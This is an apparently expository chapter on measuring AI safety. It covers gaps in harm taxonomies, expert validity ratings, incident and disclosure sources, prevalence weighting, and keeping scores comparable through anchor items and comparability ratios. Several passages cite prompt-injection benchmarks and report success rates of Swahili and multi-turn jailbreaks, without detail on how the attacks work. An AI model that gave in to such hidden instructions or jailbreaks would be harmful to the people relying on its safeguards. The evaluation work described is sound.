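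The merger looks like a mistake on the remaining test, which is whether anyone would act differently on the two harms. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write a rental advert that politely turns away families with children. The advert discriminates without containing a hateful word. A guardrail trained on slurs would probably miss it, and training it on more slurs wouldn't help.

Mo and colleagues put child abuse and animal abuse under the same specialised guardrail, because they consider the two highly correlated, but kept a separate label for each. Doing the same with hate speech and discrimination would have been better than merging them into one category. The merged category, which also includes harassment, is the largest among unsafe conversations with a single label, with 2,259 of 10,647. If a tenth of those 2,259 involve discrimination without hateful language, a guardrail could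 miss every one of them and still catch 90% of the category.

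## Finding the harms that no category covers

If a taxonomy omits a harm, or its test has no prompts about that harm, nothing in the results will show that it is missing. Merging two categories can also hide a harm, but in that case the harm is still in the data.

### Four kinds of coverage gap

| Gap | In the running example | What the evaluator sees | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No category | The list has nothing for privacy | A few odd cases under "other", or none | Add a category |
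| No items | The evaluator adds "privacy" but writes no prompts for it | A blank row | Write prompts |
| Items too easy | Every chatbot refuses every privacy prompt | A failure rate of 0% for everyone | Write harder prompts |
| Items too narrow | All the self-harm prompts concern suicide | A good score that may not hold for cutting | Write prompts on the missing parts |

The last two are the easiest to overlook, because the category exists and has a score. In AIR-Bench, for example, Zeng and colleagues found that models generally refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders. A self-harm test with only suicide prompts would have made those models look safer than they were.

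*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), by Li, Fung and colleagues, a different team from the one behind ATBench, found several of these gaps in a survey of 40 benchmarks. The survey sorted the benchmarks into ten risk categories. Seven benchmarks touched on robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves just as safely when someone rewords the request, but none was mainly about it.

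Seven benchmarks cover memory, but the six devoted to it all test whether an attacker can tamper with what an agent has stored. None of the six tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction, such as "confirm before acting", when it summarises a long conversation to save space, which can happen without an attacker. Similarly, all three benchmarks on harm to an agent's surroundings use household hazards, so they provide little evidence about damage to online services.

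InjecAgent tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. Its standard version was too easy, with most models failing almost no cases, so Li and colleagues switched to a harder one. Ten of their twelve models still failed none of the 50 cases. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7%, and it can't be used to rank the ten models.

The survey's counts are approximate because one author decided what each benchmark covered. Language models reviewed those decisions, but no second person coded the benchmarks independently.

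### Complete compared with what?

A taxonomy can be complete only for a stated scope. AILuminate deliberately excludes environmental impact, so having no prompts on that topic does not make it incomplete, but a buyer may still need evidence on it from another source.

Most benchmarks don't make their scope this clear. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 72 (34%) explicitly stated which risks they left out. With the rest, a reader has to guess whether an omission was deliberate.

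The scope should also specify whose harms count. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) calls the difference between the population a test was written for and the population that uses the system a "threat-model coverage gap". It points out that teams in a few jurisdictions wrote the standard benchmarks in English. A chatbot for Kenyan farmers could pass every category of such a benchmark and still give dangerous advice about a pesticide sold only in East Africa.

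Once the scope is clear, the evaluator needs cases from a source other than the taxonomy. Coverage is the share of in-scope cases that fit a specific category. This share depends on where the cases come from, so it is best to use several sources with different weaknesses.

### Expert review

Test developers usually begin by asking experts whether the items represent the construct. Besides the content validity ratio, which asks whether an item is essential, they use the content validity index, which asks whether it is relevant. Each expert rates each item from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant), and

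I-CVI = experts who give the item a 3 or 4 / all experts

The "I" stands for item. With more than five experts, the index should be at least 0.78, according to *Development and evaluation of the content validity, practicability and feasibility*, a study of an assessment for people with dementia.

Small panels can agree by luck. *Design and validation of the presenteeism scale in nursing* adjusts for this with a modified kappa. If *A* of *N* experts approve an item, the probability of exactly that result from coin flips is

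*P*c = *N*! / (*A*! (*N* − *A*)!) × 0.5^*N*

and the adjusted index is (I-CVI − *P*c) / (1 − *P*c). Suppose eight experts review three prompts for the self-harm category:

| Prompt | Experts who approve | I-CVI | *P*c | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how to hide cuts from a parent | 8 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 1.00 |
| Asks for a starvation diet | 7 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| Asks how risky skydiving is | 3 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

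The evaluator would drop the skydiving prompt. The average I-CVI of the remaining two is 0.94, above the usual standard of 0.8 for a whole test. A stricter version, the share of items that every expert approves, is 0.5 here. This score tends to fall as the panel grows. If each expert approves a good item 95% of the time, a panel of three will be unanimous on 86% of good items and a panel of ten on 60%.

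A self-harm test with no prompt about suicide scored 0.94 because the index is based on experts' ratings of whether the existing prompts belong in the test. To find missing harms, the evaluator should ask the experts to list the harms they would expect before they see the taxonomy. If they name 40 harms within the scope and 34 have both a category and a prompt, coverage is 85%. The most useful result is the list of six harms that lack a category, a prompt, or both.

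The choice of experts matters too, because a panel of machine learning researchers would probably miss some harms that a school counsellor would think of. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, notes a concern that categories derived from regulation or theory may miss failures in deployed systems. Kong considers this especially serious in child safety, where specialised standards and practitioners' experience shape what counts as a risk.

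### Coding real cases: the injury model

A more demanding test is to try to classify every case in a set of real cases. Ahmadian and colleagues did this with the injury classification ICECI. They drew a random sample of 322 from the 2,004 injured patients who came to the largest trauma centre in southeast Iran between January and March 2016, and collected the details by interview. Two coders classified the cases independently, using ICECI's additional modules when the core module had no suitable code.

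The coders' kappa was 0.88, and most of their disagreements concerned car crashes. High agreement matters here because coders who often disagree about which category fits will probably also disagree about whether any category fits.

ICECI could not classify some part of the data for 25 patients, or 8%. The problem was the patient's activity in 18 cases, the object involved in six and the place in one. Coverage was therefore 92%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. (The paper's abstract also gives a figure of 70%, which does not follow from these results.)

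Even the 92% depends on what counts as covered. The coders put the activities of 85 patients under "other". If only the 18 unclassifiable activities count as gaps, ICECI covered 94% of activities. If "other" also counts as a gap, it covered between 68% and 74%, depending on how many of the 18 are also among the 85. An evaluator should report coverage both ways, because a residual category can otherwise make a scheme's coverage look nearly complete.

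A sample of this size is more likely to reveal common gaps than rare ones. If a missing type of injury makes up 1% of cases, a sample of 322 has a 96% chance of including at least one such case. At 0.1%, the chance is 28%. A winter sample from one hospital will also contain few swimming accidents and nobody who died before reaching the hospital.

### What the residual category can reveal

An AI evaluator can run the same test on a few hundred incident reports or real conversations, then read everything raters put under "other". It helps if raters describe each of these cases in a few words. According to *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, annotators for the safety dataset Aegis 2.0 could enter free text for risks that no category covered.

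Suppose the seven violating "other" responses in the running example turn out to be five home addresses, one forged prescription and one piece of dangerous cooking advice. The addresses justify a new privacy category, because the developer would need a separate fix for them and there are probably more of them. The forged prescription probably belongs under nonviolent crime, so the codebook needs a clearer definition of that category. The single case of cooking advice can stay in "other" until the next review, because each new category makes results harder to compare with earlier ones.

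Raters may force cases into the nearest existing category, so a nearly empty "other" category does not prove that the list is complete. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) classified risks that developers had described in their model documentation. Under a first taxonomy, which had no category for system failures, over 62% of the risks landed in "representation and toxicity". Under a second, which had one, 37% were classified as system failures and 44% as discrimination and toxicity. A reader of the first result alone would have thought developers worried mostly about offensive or biased output, when many were describing bugs and poor performance.

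A language model did that sorting, and judge models may be particularly unlikely to use residual categories. In the clustering study, GPT-4 was asked to label six clusters of prompts and told to use "other" for anything outside the existing categories, but it never used that label. Six clusters are weak evidence, but it would be easy to test a judge on cases known to fit none of the named categories.

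### Laws, policies and other benchmarks

Laws and company policies provide a ready-made list of forbidden harms. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues compared three benchmarks with the 45 mid-level categories of AIR 2024, which its developers compiled from such documents.

| Benchmark | Categories covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 32 of 45 | 71% |
| HEx-PHI | 23 of 45 | 51% |
| HarmBench | 12 of 45 | 27% |

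Twenty-one of the categories appeared in no more than one of the three benchmarks. Those missing from all three included automated decision-making, non-consensual nudity, unfair market practices and discrimination against protected groups. SALAD-Bench combined eight earlier public benchmarks, so merging existing tests had not filled these gaps.

At least one gap in the three older benchmarks mattered. Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models on their own benchmark, asking each to decide whether people with particular financial profiles qualified for a loan. Most models gave a decision without warning against using it in practice. A developer who relied on the older benchmarks would have had no score for this behavior.

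These figures describe benchmarks from 2024 and shouldn't be used to judge today's. The comparison also favours AIR-Bench, which covers all 45 categories because Zeng and colleagues built it from the same list. An evaluator may not want every category that appears in a law. "Disrupting social order" was also missing from all three benchmarks, but some evaluators would leave it out deliberately because a government could use it against ordinary protest, and they should say so in their scope.

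The clustering study compared benchmarks with each other instead. Its five datasets emphasized different harms, with GretelAI concentrating on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm. Their prompts also differed in format. The median prompt length was between 55 and 136 characters in three datasets and over 700 in the other two, so a chatbot that fails mainly when a request is buried in a long story could do well on the three with short prompts.

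This method takes little effort and shows which harms one benchmark covers and another omits. It can't find a harm that all of them omit, and according to the paper, the five benchmarks may share a Western view of harm.

### Incident records and other sources of cases

Incident records show which harms have already occurred. Rao and colleagues compared 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database with two other sources. One was the risks that researchers had described, as collected in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The other was model cards, the documentation that developers publish with their models, from the platform Hugging Face. This table gives each category's share of the risks or incidents in each source:

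| Category | Model cards | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

A taxonomy built only from model cards might omit fraud, which together with other scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents, while one built only from incidents might omit environmental damage. The larger differences are probably real, but the exact shares are uncertain because a language model did much of the classification and matched human labels only 83% of the time when tested on the repository.

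#### Model cards

Few developers write much about risk, even though they know their models well. Of about 461,000 model cards, 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. Most still contained the unedited template. Rao and colleagues included duplicates when they calculated the shares in the table, so a paragraph that hundreds of developers copied counts hundreds of times.

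Developers also tend to describe what a model does and leave out what people might do with it. One video model's card lists "outputs realistic faces" as a risk. From that phrase, people could have predicted little about one of the incidents, a scam in which deepfake videos cost Canadian immigrants thousands of dollars.

#### Company filings

Companies listed in the United States must disclose material risks to investors in their filings, and can be liable for misleading them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well these filings cover AI harms. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and found 1,901 for which a company involved had filed reports before and after the incident. They then used the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy to check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

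In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose the risk type before the incident or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of incidents that damaged the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In one such incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet's filings mentioned no risk of that type. Companies reported fewer than 2% of all 1,901 incidents.

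Even these figures overstate disclosure, because a general warning that AI may produce errors counts as disclosing any incident of that type. The undisclosed share of system failures fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26, but the share for harms to society fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

The difference is probably because filings are written for investors. A passenger injured by a car can sue, but nobody in particular can sue over a weaker press. Filings are therefore a reasonable source for harms that cost companies money and a very poor one for other harms. They also exclude private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

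#### Social media

People complain online about things that no journalist would cover. Rowe and colleagues used a language model to build a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories from 575,000 Reddit posts, without showing it any existing taxonomy. Their taxonomy fully covered 13 of MIT's 24 subdomains, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems.

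The Reddit taxonomy also contained harms that MIT's lacked, such as unpredictable pay algorithms for gig workers, training on people's data without their consent, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. An evaluator could turn some of these into test items, for example by checking whether a companion chatbot discourages users from relying on it alone.

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so it is a poor place to learn how AI affects elderly people in Indonesia. Everyday annoyances also dominate the posts, about 45% of which involved user frustration. Because the researchers built categories from the most common topics, rare ones did not get their own. Their taxonomy includes cyberattacks but does not mention weapons development, which is not a good reason to leave weapons out of an evaluation.

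The filter that selects posts can also create gaps. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts that their filter had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, and report that it caught 97% of the posts about harm. That figure holds only for an equal mix of accepted and rejected posts, and the filter rejected most of the 5.7 million posts collected. One of the 50 rejected posts they checked was about a harm. If the same 2% holds across about five million rejected posts, the filter missed about 100,000 posts about harm and caught roughly 80%. One post is far too few for a precise estimate, but a larger sample of rejected posts would show whether the filter systematically misses a particular harm.

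### Harms that leave no incident

Incident databases depend mostly on the press. More than two thirds of the 9,001 incidents came from an OECD monitor that groups news reports. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that such databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world.

Better reporting would still miss some harms, because an incident needs an event that somebody can date and connect to an AI system. Suppose a million students each end up slightly worse at writing because chatbots draft their essays. The total harm might be large, but it would have no date, and no student could show that a chatbot caused it. Rao and colleagues similarly argue that systemic harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. They therefore regard researchers' greater attention to socioeconomic harm as foresight, not as a mistake that the incident data corrects.

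Incident records also can't contain a harm that hasn't happened yet. If no database lists a pandemic caused with AI help, that is very weak evidence that a model wouldn't assist with one. For severe harms, waiting for the first case defeats the purpose of testing, so evaluators have to rely on expert review and on reasoning about what a system could do, and accept that some categories they include will never produce an incident.

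So an evaluator should use incidents to add categories but almost never to delete them.

### Open-ended searches

All the methods so far compare a taxonomy with harms that somebody has already described or reported. To find others, evaluators have to look for failures without deciding in advance what they are. Yu and colleagues found that few benchmarks do:

| What the benchmark looks for | Number | Share |
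|---|---|---|
| Known risks, with tests fixed in advance | 170 | 81% |
| New examples of anticipated risks | 33 | 16% |
| Problems documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 | 2% |
| Failures that nobody anticipated | 2 | 1% |

They describe their counts as indicative, but the imbalance is too large for coding errors to explain. Some imbalance is reasonable, because benchmarks need fixed tests to compare models fairly, and 210 open-ended searches would not allow that. The concern is that so few projects are looking for the risks that the next fixed tests should include.

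To find harms that no category covers, evaluators can have a program mutate existing prompts, have a language model write new tests, let several agents interact and watch for behaviour that a single agent would not show, or invite outsiders to submit failures. Yu and colleagues recommend crediting contributors and adding their validated findings to numbered versions of the benchmark.

These methods differ in how well they find harms outside the original list. On benchmarks such as HarmBench, automated attackers now find more weaknesses than human testers, faster and at lower cost. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* objects that these benchmarks fix the harms, attack types and contexts in advance. A program that finds 500 new ways to obtain bomb-making instructions improves the items in one category, but it will not discover that the chatbot also encourages lonely users to stop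 seeing their friends unless somebody has told it to count that as a failure. People with varied experience are still useful for finding unlisted harms, even if they find fewer failures per hour.

Evaluators can also compare two independent searches to estimate roughly how many types of failure remain undiscovered. Epidemiologists do this with two incomplete registers, using the overlap to estimate how many cases neither contains. If one team finds 30 types of failure, another finds 40, and 20 are the same, the estimated total is 30 × 40 / 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same obvious failures, which is likely when they have similar backgrounds or use the same language model.

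### Can a good score elsewhere make up for a gap?

A gap would matter less if models that did well on the tested harms also did well on the others. Li and colleagues tested whether safety rankings carry over by comparing twelve models on four agent benchmarks. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. *W* was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, so they found no evidence that the rankings agreed.

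Some models' safety rankings reversed sharply between benchmarks. Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, and the best on AgentDojo, which tests whether they resist hostile instructions hidden in the material they process. GPT-5.4 was among the safest models on AgentHarm, but every attack on it in AgentDojo succeeded.

The study's main result is weaker than it appears. One model had no AgentHarm score, so *W* covered only eleven models. Ten of those eleven tied at zero on InjecAgent, so one of the four rankings contained almost no information. With so few models, the study could also have missed moderate agreement.

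The benchmarks mostly test different risks, although Li and colleagues call the results contradictory. A model can be good at refusing malicious users but still miss hidden instructions. Either way, a buyer who has only an AgentHarm score should not assume anything about how the model handles hidden instructions.

### Weighting by how often a harm comes up

Evaluators choose how many prompts each category gets, so an overall score says little about what users will encounter. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying each category's failure rate by how common such requests are:

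expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They illustrate this with the AIR-Bench results of Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early 2024, and with WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions. The main table in their paper swaps some figures for violence and sexual content. These are the values recalculated from the formula, using the refusal rates in their appendix:

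| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Expected failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates for sexual content and self-harm are fairly similar, but the expected number of failures is about a thousand times higher for sexual content. A developer who wanted to reduce total failures would start there.

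That would often be the wrong priority, because the formula leaves out severity. If one failure on self-harm does more than a thousand times as much damage as one on sexual content, self-harm is still the bigger problem. The calculation also assumes that a model fails as often on ordinary queries as on test prompts, and that WildChat's users resemble those of other chatbots. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias and present their numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates.

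Weighted results can also reflect a model's popularity more than its safety. In another example, the same researchers estimated the potential harm from chatbots' responses to American teenagers in scenarios about suicide attempts. Two models fell below the standard equally often, in 12.5% of cases, but the estimated burden was about 14 times higher for one, mainly because far more teenagers use it. A public health agency would want to know about that difference, but it would not help a parent much in choosing between the two models.

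Prevalence is a good guide to how many prompts a category deserves, but not to whether the category should exist, since the most severe harms are often among the rarest. Prevalence can also show how much an untested category could affect the overall failure rate. Suppose the evaluator in the running example learns that 10% of the hazardous requests from real users concern privacy, which none of the 1,000 prompts covered, and that the measured failure rate of 7% holds for the other 90%. The true overall rate could then be anywhere from 6.3%, if the chatbot never fails on privacy, to 16.3%, if it always does. The manager who promised to release only below 8% can't find out whether the true rate meets that limit by adding prompts in the existing categories, but even 100 privacy prompts would narrow the range considerably.

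## Keeping results comparable when models and categories change

Adding 100 privacy prompts to the running example narrows a coverage gap but also changes the test. If the old version of the chatbot scored 7% without those prompts and the new version scores 6% with them, nobody can tell from these two scores whether the chatbot became safer.

### Four sources of drift

Drift is a change over time in what a score or category means. It has four main sources, and each needs its own check.

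| What changes | Effect on the measured violation rate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model gains abilities that the prompts don't exercise, such as running code | Too low, because the hazard grows while the rate stays put | Test the new abilities separately, and rate the severity of violating responses |
| Items stop distinguishing between models, because training has caught up with them or they have leaked | Falls towards zero, and gaps between models shrink | Count the items that every recent model passes, and compare old prompts with fresh ones |
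| Raters or their policies change | Rises if they become stricter, falls if they become more lenient | Have the new raters score a fixed set of old responses |
| Somebody redefines the categories | Rises in a category that becomes broader, and usually falls in its neighbours | Code the same responses under both definitions |

The first source is the easiest to overlook because the violation rate doesn't change. Suppose 2% of responses to hacking prompts break the rules this year, the same as last year. If last year's chatbot wrote attack code that didn't run and this year's writes code that does, the danger has grown a lot.

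The others often happen together, since a team that rewrites its codebook tends to update the judge and the prompts as well. The evaluator can separate them by changing one thing at a time:

| Model | Prompts | Judge | Codebook | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | Old | 7.0% |
| Old | Old | New | Old | 6.4% |
| Old | Old | New | New | 5.4% |
| Old | New | New | New | 5.9% |
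| New | New | New | New | 4.5% |

The published figures would show a fall of 2.5 percentage points, from 7.0% to 4.5%. Only the last step, a fall of 1.4 points, comes from the model. The split is approximate because the size of each step can depend on the order of the changes.

The first three rows require only saved responses. The fourth requires the old model, which the provider may withdraw, so it is best to run the new prompts on it while it is still available.

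### When items stop distinguishing between models

A dataset is saturated when almost every model passes almost every item. Stewart and colleagues left three saturated HELM Safety datasets out of their audit: AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful prompts from XSTest. Mean pass rates on these datasets were between 0.92 and 0.94, too high to separate the models well.

Item response theory (IRT) gives a way to measure the loss. An item with discrimination *a* that a chatbot passes with probability *p* contributes this much information about the chatbot's ability:

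information = *a*² × *p* × (1 − *p*)

For a given discrimination, an item provides the most information when *p* is 50%. At 93%, it provides about a quarter as much, so an evaluator needs nearly four times as many items for the same precision. At 99%, the evaluator needs about 25 times as many as at 50%.

Saturation also shrinks the differences between models' overall scores. If HELM Safety's five datasets count equally, two models that differ by 20 points on HarmBench and tie on the other four differ by only 4 points overall, which a reader could easily take for a minor difference.

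Stewart and colleagues point out that saturated items may still measure weaker models well, and a developer can use them to catch a new version that fails what every earlier version passed.

Treating saturation as proof that developers have solved the problem is risky. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) describes a case in Swahili. In 2024, Deng and colleagues reported that about 83% of Swahili jailbreak attempts drew an unsafe response from a 2023-era model. When Marx and Dunaiski revisited the question in 2026, developers had largely blocked that attack, which used single translated prompts. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation still worked in roughly 42% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and language. An evaluator who had kept only the original prompts would have recorded few unsafe responses and missed that multi-turn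 attacks still worked.

### Anchor items and score linking

Replacing saturated items makes the test useful again but breaks the comparison with earlier results. Educational testers have the same problem whenever they need a new exam because pupils have seen the old one. They solve it by including some questions from the old test in the new one. These shared questions are called anchor items, and using them to put both sets of scores on one scale is called linking.

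Suppose the evaluator replaces 800 of the 1,000 prompts and keeps 200 as anchors. The old version of the chatbot broke the rules on 7% of the old test, and the new version breaks them on 5% of the new one. But on the 200 anchors, each version broke the rules 12 times, or 6%. This suggests that the new prompts are easier and the chatbot is about as safe as before. Each 6% has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so the evidence from one chatbot is weak, and it is better to run many chatbots on the anchors.

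With many chatbots, the evaluator can link the tests through IRT. Because analysts usually reset the average ability to 0 for each new group, the average chatbot scores 0 every year, even if all of them have become safer. The anchors reveal the shift, because an unchanged prompt should look easier to a safer group:

| Anchor | Difficulty estimated from 2025 chatbots | Difficulty estimated from 2026 chatbots |
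|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The conversion between the scales is

value on old scale = *A* × value on new scale + *B*

*A* is the standard deviation of the anchors' old difficulties divided by that of their new ones, and *B* is the constant that makes the anchors' average difficulties match after conversion. Here both are 1. The same conversion applies to the chatbots' abilities, so the average 2026 chatbot, with an ability of 0 on the new scale, has an ability of 1 on the old one, an improvement of one standard deviation. A real test would need far more than three anchors.

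Anchors should cover the same mix of harms as the whole test, and they have to stay secret. If they leak into training data, newer chatbots will pass them without being safer in general. The anchors will then look easier than they should, *B* will be too large, and the evaluator will overstate the improvement. AILuminate could easily use anchors because its official prompts are confidential and it has reserve prompts to rotate in. It would only have to keep part of the official set fixed at each rotation.

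AILuminate's grades work differently. Ghosh and colleagues divide a chatbot's violation rate by that of a reference system, which is the worse of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 to just under 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". They expect the reference to improve over time and raise the standard. A chatbot that never changes could therefore receive these grades:

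| Year | Chatbot's rate | Reference's rate | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 1.0 | Good |
| 2 | 2% | 1% | 2.0 | Fair |
| 3 | 2% | 0.6% | 3.3 | Poor |

Relative grading suits a buyer who wants to know how a chatbot compares with today's alternatives. The grades can't be used to track a product over time without the violation rates behind them, because only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold (a violation rate of at most 0.1%).

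### Checking whether an item has changed for newer models

Linking assumes that the anchors themselves still work as they did. Evaluators can check this with differential item functioning (DIF), by comparing older and newer models that have the same overall ability. Suppose 12 older and 16 newer models answer an anchor prompt about picking a lock:

| Ability band | Older models that pass | Newer models that pass | Odds ratio |
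|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 4 of 8 | 5 of 6 | 5 |
| High | 3 of 4 | 9 of 10 | 3 |

The Mantel-Haenszel method pools the two bands into a single odds ratio of about 4.1. Newer models therefore seem to do better on this prompt than their general safety would predict. The prompt may have leaked, or developers may have trained heavily on requests about burglary. Either way, evaluators should probably stop using it as an anchor.

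However, the evidence for dropping it is weak. Even if all 28 models were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The models are probably not independent, because developers often release several versions of one model. If the 16 newer models come from four families, the evaluator has closer to four independent results than 16.

Stewart and colleagues faced this difficulty when comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. They set a minimum of eight models per group for practical reasons and say that nobody has validated it as a sample size. They also avoided more elaborate IRT methods that rely on choosing trustworthy anchors, because it isn't clear that these work with such small, related groups. Comparing generations is also complicated, because if one developer released most of the newer models, a difference between generations may really be a difference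 between developers.

An evaluator can still use differential item functioning (DIF) to decide which anchors to reread. A pattern of DIF across many similar prompts deserves more trust than DIF in a single item, especially if the pattern remains when the evaluator leaves out each model family in turn.

### How injury statistics handle a revision

For most of the twentieth century, the United States adopted a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for death statistics about once a decade, though it kept the ninth from 1979 to 1998. The tenth, introduced for deaths in 1999, increased the number of categories from about 5,000 to about 8,000 and changed some coding rules. Without a way to link the two editions, nobody could have told whether a change in the number of deaths recorded for a cause between 1998 and 1999 reflected a change in mortality or the new classification.

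Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the effect of the switch using a large sample of 1996 death certificates with a cause of death coded under both editions (dual coding). For each cause, they calculated a comparability ratio, which is the number of deaths under the new edition divided by the number under the old. Because the deaths are the same, any departure from 1 comes from the classification.

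The ratios in the next table come from the CDC, except the one for falls, which comes from the National Safety Council's *Technical Appendix Introduction*.

| Cause of death | Comparability ratio | Effect of the new edition on the count |
|---|---|---|
| All unintentional injuries | 1.0251 | +2.5% |
| Motor vehicle injuries | 0.9527 | −4.7% |
| Poisoning | 1.0365 | +3.7% |
| Suicide | 1.0022 | +0.2% |
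| Homicide | 1.0020 | +0.2% |
| Firearm injuries | 1.0012 | +0.1% |
| Falls | 0.8409 | −15.9% |

Switching from the ninth edition to the tenth would have lowered the raw count of deaths from falls by about 16%, even with no change in how many people died. The National Safety Council thinks the probable cause is a single code for fractures with an unspecified cause, which accounted for 3,679 deaths in 1998. The ninth edition included that code in its range for falls, and the tenth edition's range has no similar code.

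Name changes were a poor guide to which counts would stop being comparable. ICD-10 renamed suicide "intentional self-harm" and homicide "assault", and neither count changed much. Pneumonia kept its name, but the rules for choosing the underlying cause of death changed. Under ICD-10, coders treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions and record the other condition instead, so the pneumonia count fell substantially. For AI evaluators, a new precedence or default rule therefore calls for dual coding even if every category definition stays the same.

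To compare 1998 with 1999, the CDC multiplies the 1998 rate by the ratio. It warns against using the same ratios for separate age, race or sex groups, because the specific causes of death within each category may differ between groups. Anderson and colleagues call their ratios preliminary and advise using them "with prudence".

The published ratios also differ, which is another reason for caution. The National Safety Council's *Selected Unintentional Injury Code Groupings* gives 1.0305 for unintentional injuries (interval 1.0278 to 1.0333) and 0.9754 for motor vehicles (interval 0.9742 to 0.9766). The CDC's figures lie outside both intervals, so sampling error probably isn't the main reason for the difference. The two sources may use different rounds of the estimates or group the codes differently. An analyst who adjusts a series should state which set of ratios they used.

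The CDC also publishes a matrix that groups the injury codes for analysis. According to CDC's *Overview and Implications*, its statisticians finalized the ICD-10 version based on logic and internal consistency, not on whether the final ratios were near 1. The old grouping had mistakenly counted suicides by crashing a motor vehicle as traffic injuries, although nothing in the codes indicated that they happened in traffic. The new version corrected this, even though keeping the mistake would have made the old and new figures easier to compare.

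### Dual coding an AI taxonomy

Suppose the evaluator revises the codebook, and raters code 1,000 flagged responses under both versions. They put 200 in "nonviolent crime" under the old version and 180 under the new, which gives a ratio of 0.90.

Last year, 4.0% of the chatbot's responses were violations in this category. Multiplying by the ratio gives the equivalent rate under the new codebook, 4.0% × 0.90 = 3.6%. This year's rate, measured with the new codebook, is 3.5%, so the rate has barely changed. Without the ratio, the team would have reported that violations fell by an eighth.

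The ratio gives only the net effect, so the evaluator should also publish how many responses moved. Two very different revisions could produce the same ratio:

| | Small revision | Large revision |
|---|---|---|
| In the category under both versions | 170 | 100 |
| Only under the old version | 30 | 100 |
| Only under the new version | 10 | 80 |
| Comparability ratio | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.78 to 1.03 |
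| Last year's rate on the new basis | 3.4% to 3.8% | 3.1% to 4.1% |

The intervals come from the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

√((only old + only new) / (old total × new total))

The large revision moved half of the old category's responses out of it. The evaluator should probably give the new category a different name and start a new series, even though the totals are close.

A new codebook can change which responses break the rules, whereas every death certificate counts as a death under either edition. If the new codebook forbids some lock-picking advice that the old one allowed, the 1,000 flagged responses won't include it, and the ratio will be too low. The sample should therefore also include some unflagged responses, weighted to match their share of the test.

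The CDC's warning about subgroups also applies here. Suppose the revision moves only drug crimes out of the category. A chatbot whose violations mostly involve drugs will have a ratio far below 0.90, while one whose violations mostly involve fraud will have a ratio near 1. It is safer to dual-code responses from several chatbots and check whether their ratios agree before applying one ratio to all.

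### Three revisions of AI taxonomies

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a preliminary benchmark that MLCommons published that year. Nearly every part of the test changed between v0.5 and its successor, AILuminate v1.0.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard categories defined | 13 | 12 |
| Categories tested | 7 | 12 |
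| Prompts | 43,090, built from templates | 12,000 official and 12,000 practice, written by suppliers |
| Elections | A separate category | Part of specialized advice |
| Non-sexual child abuse | Listed under nonviolent crimes, though physical abuse goes under violent crimes | Violent crimes |
| Hacking | Not listed | Nonviolent crimes |

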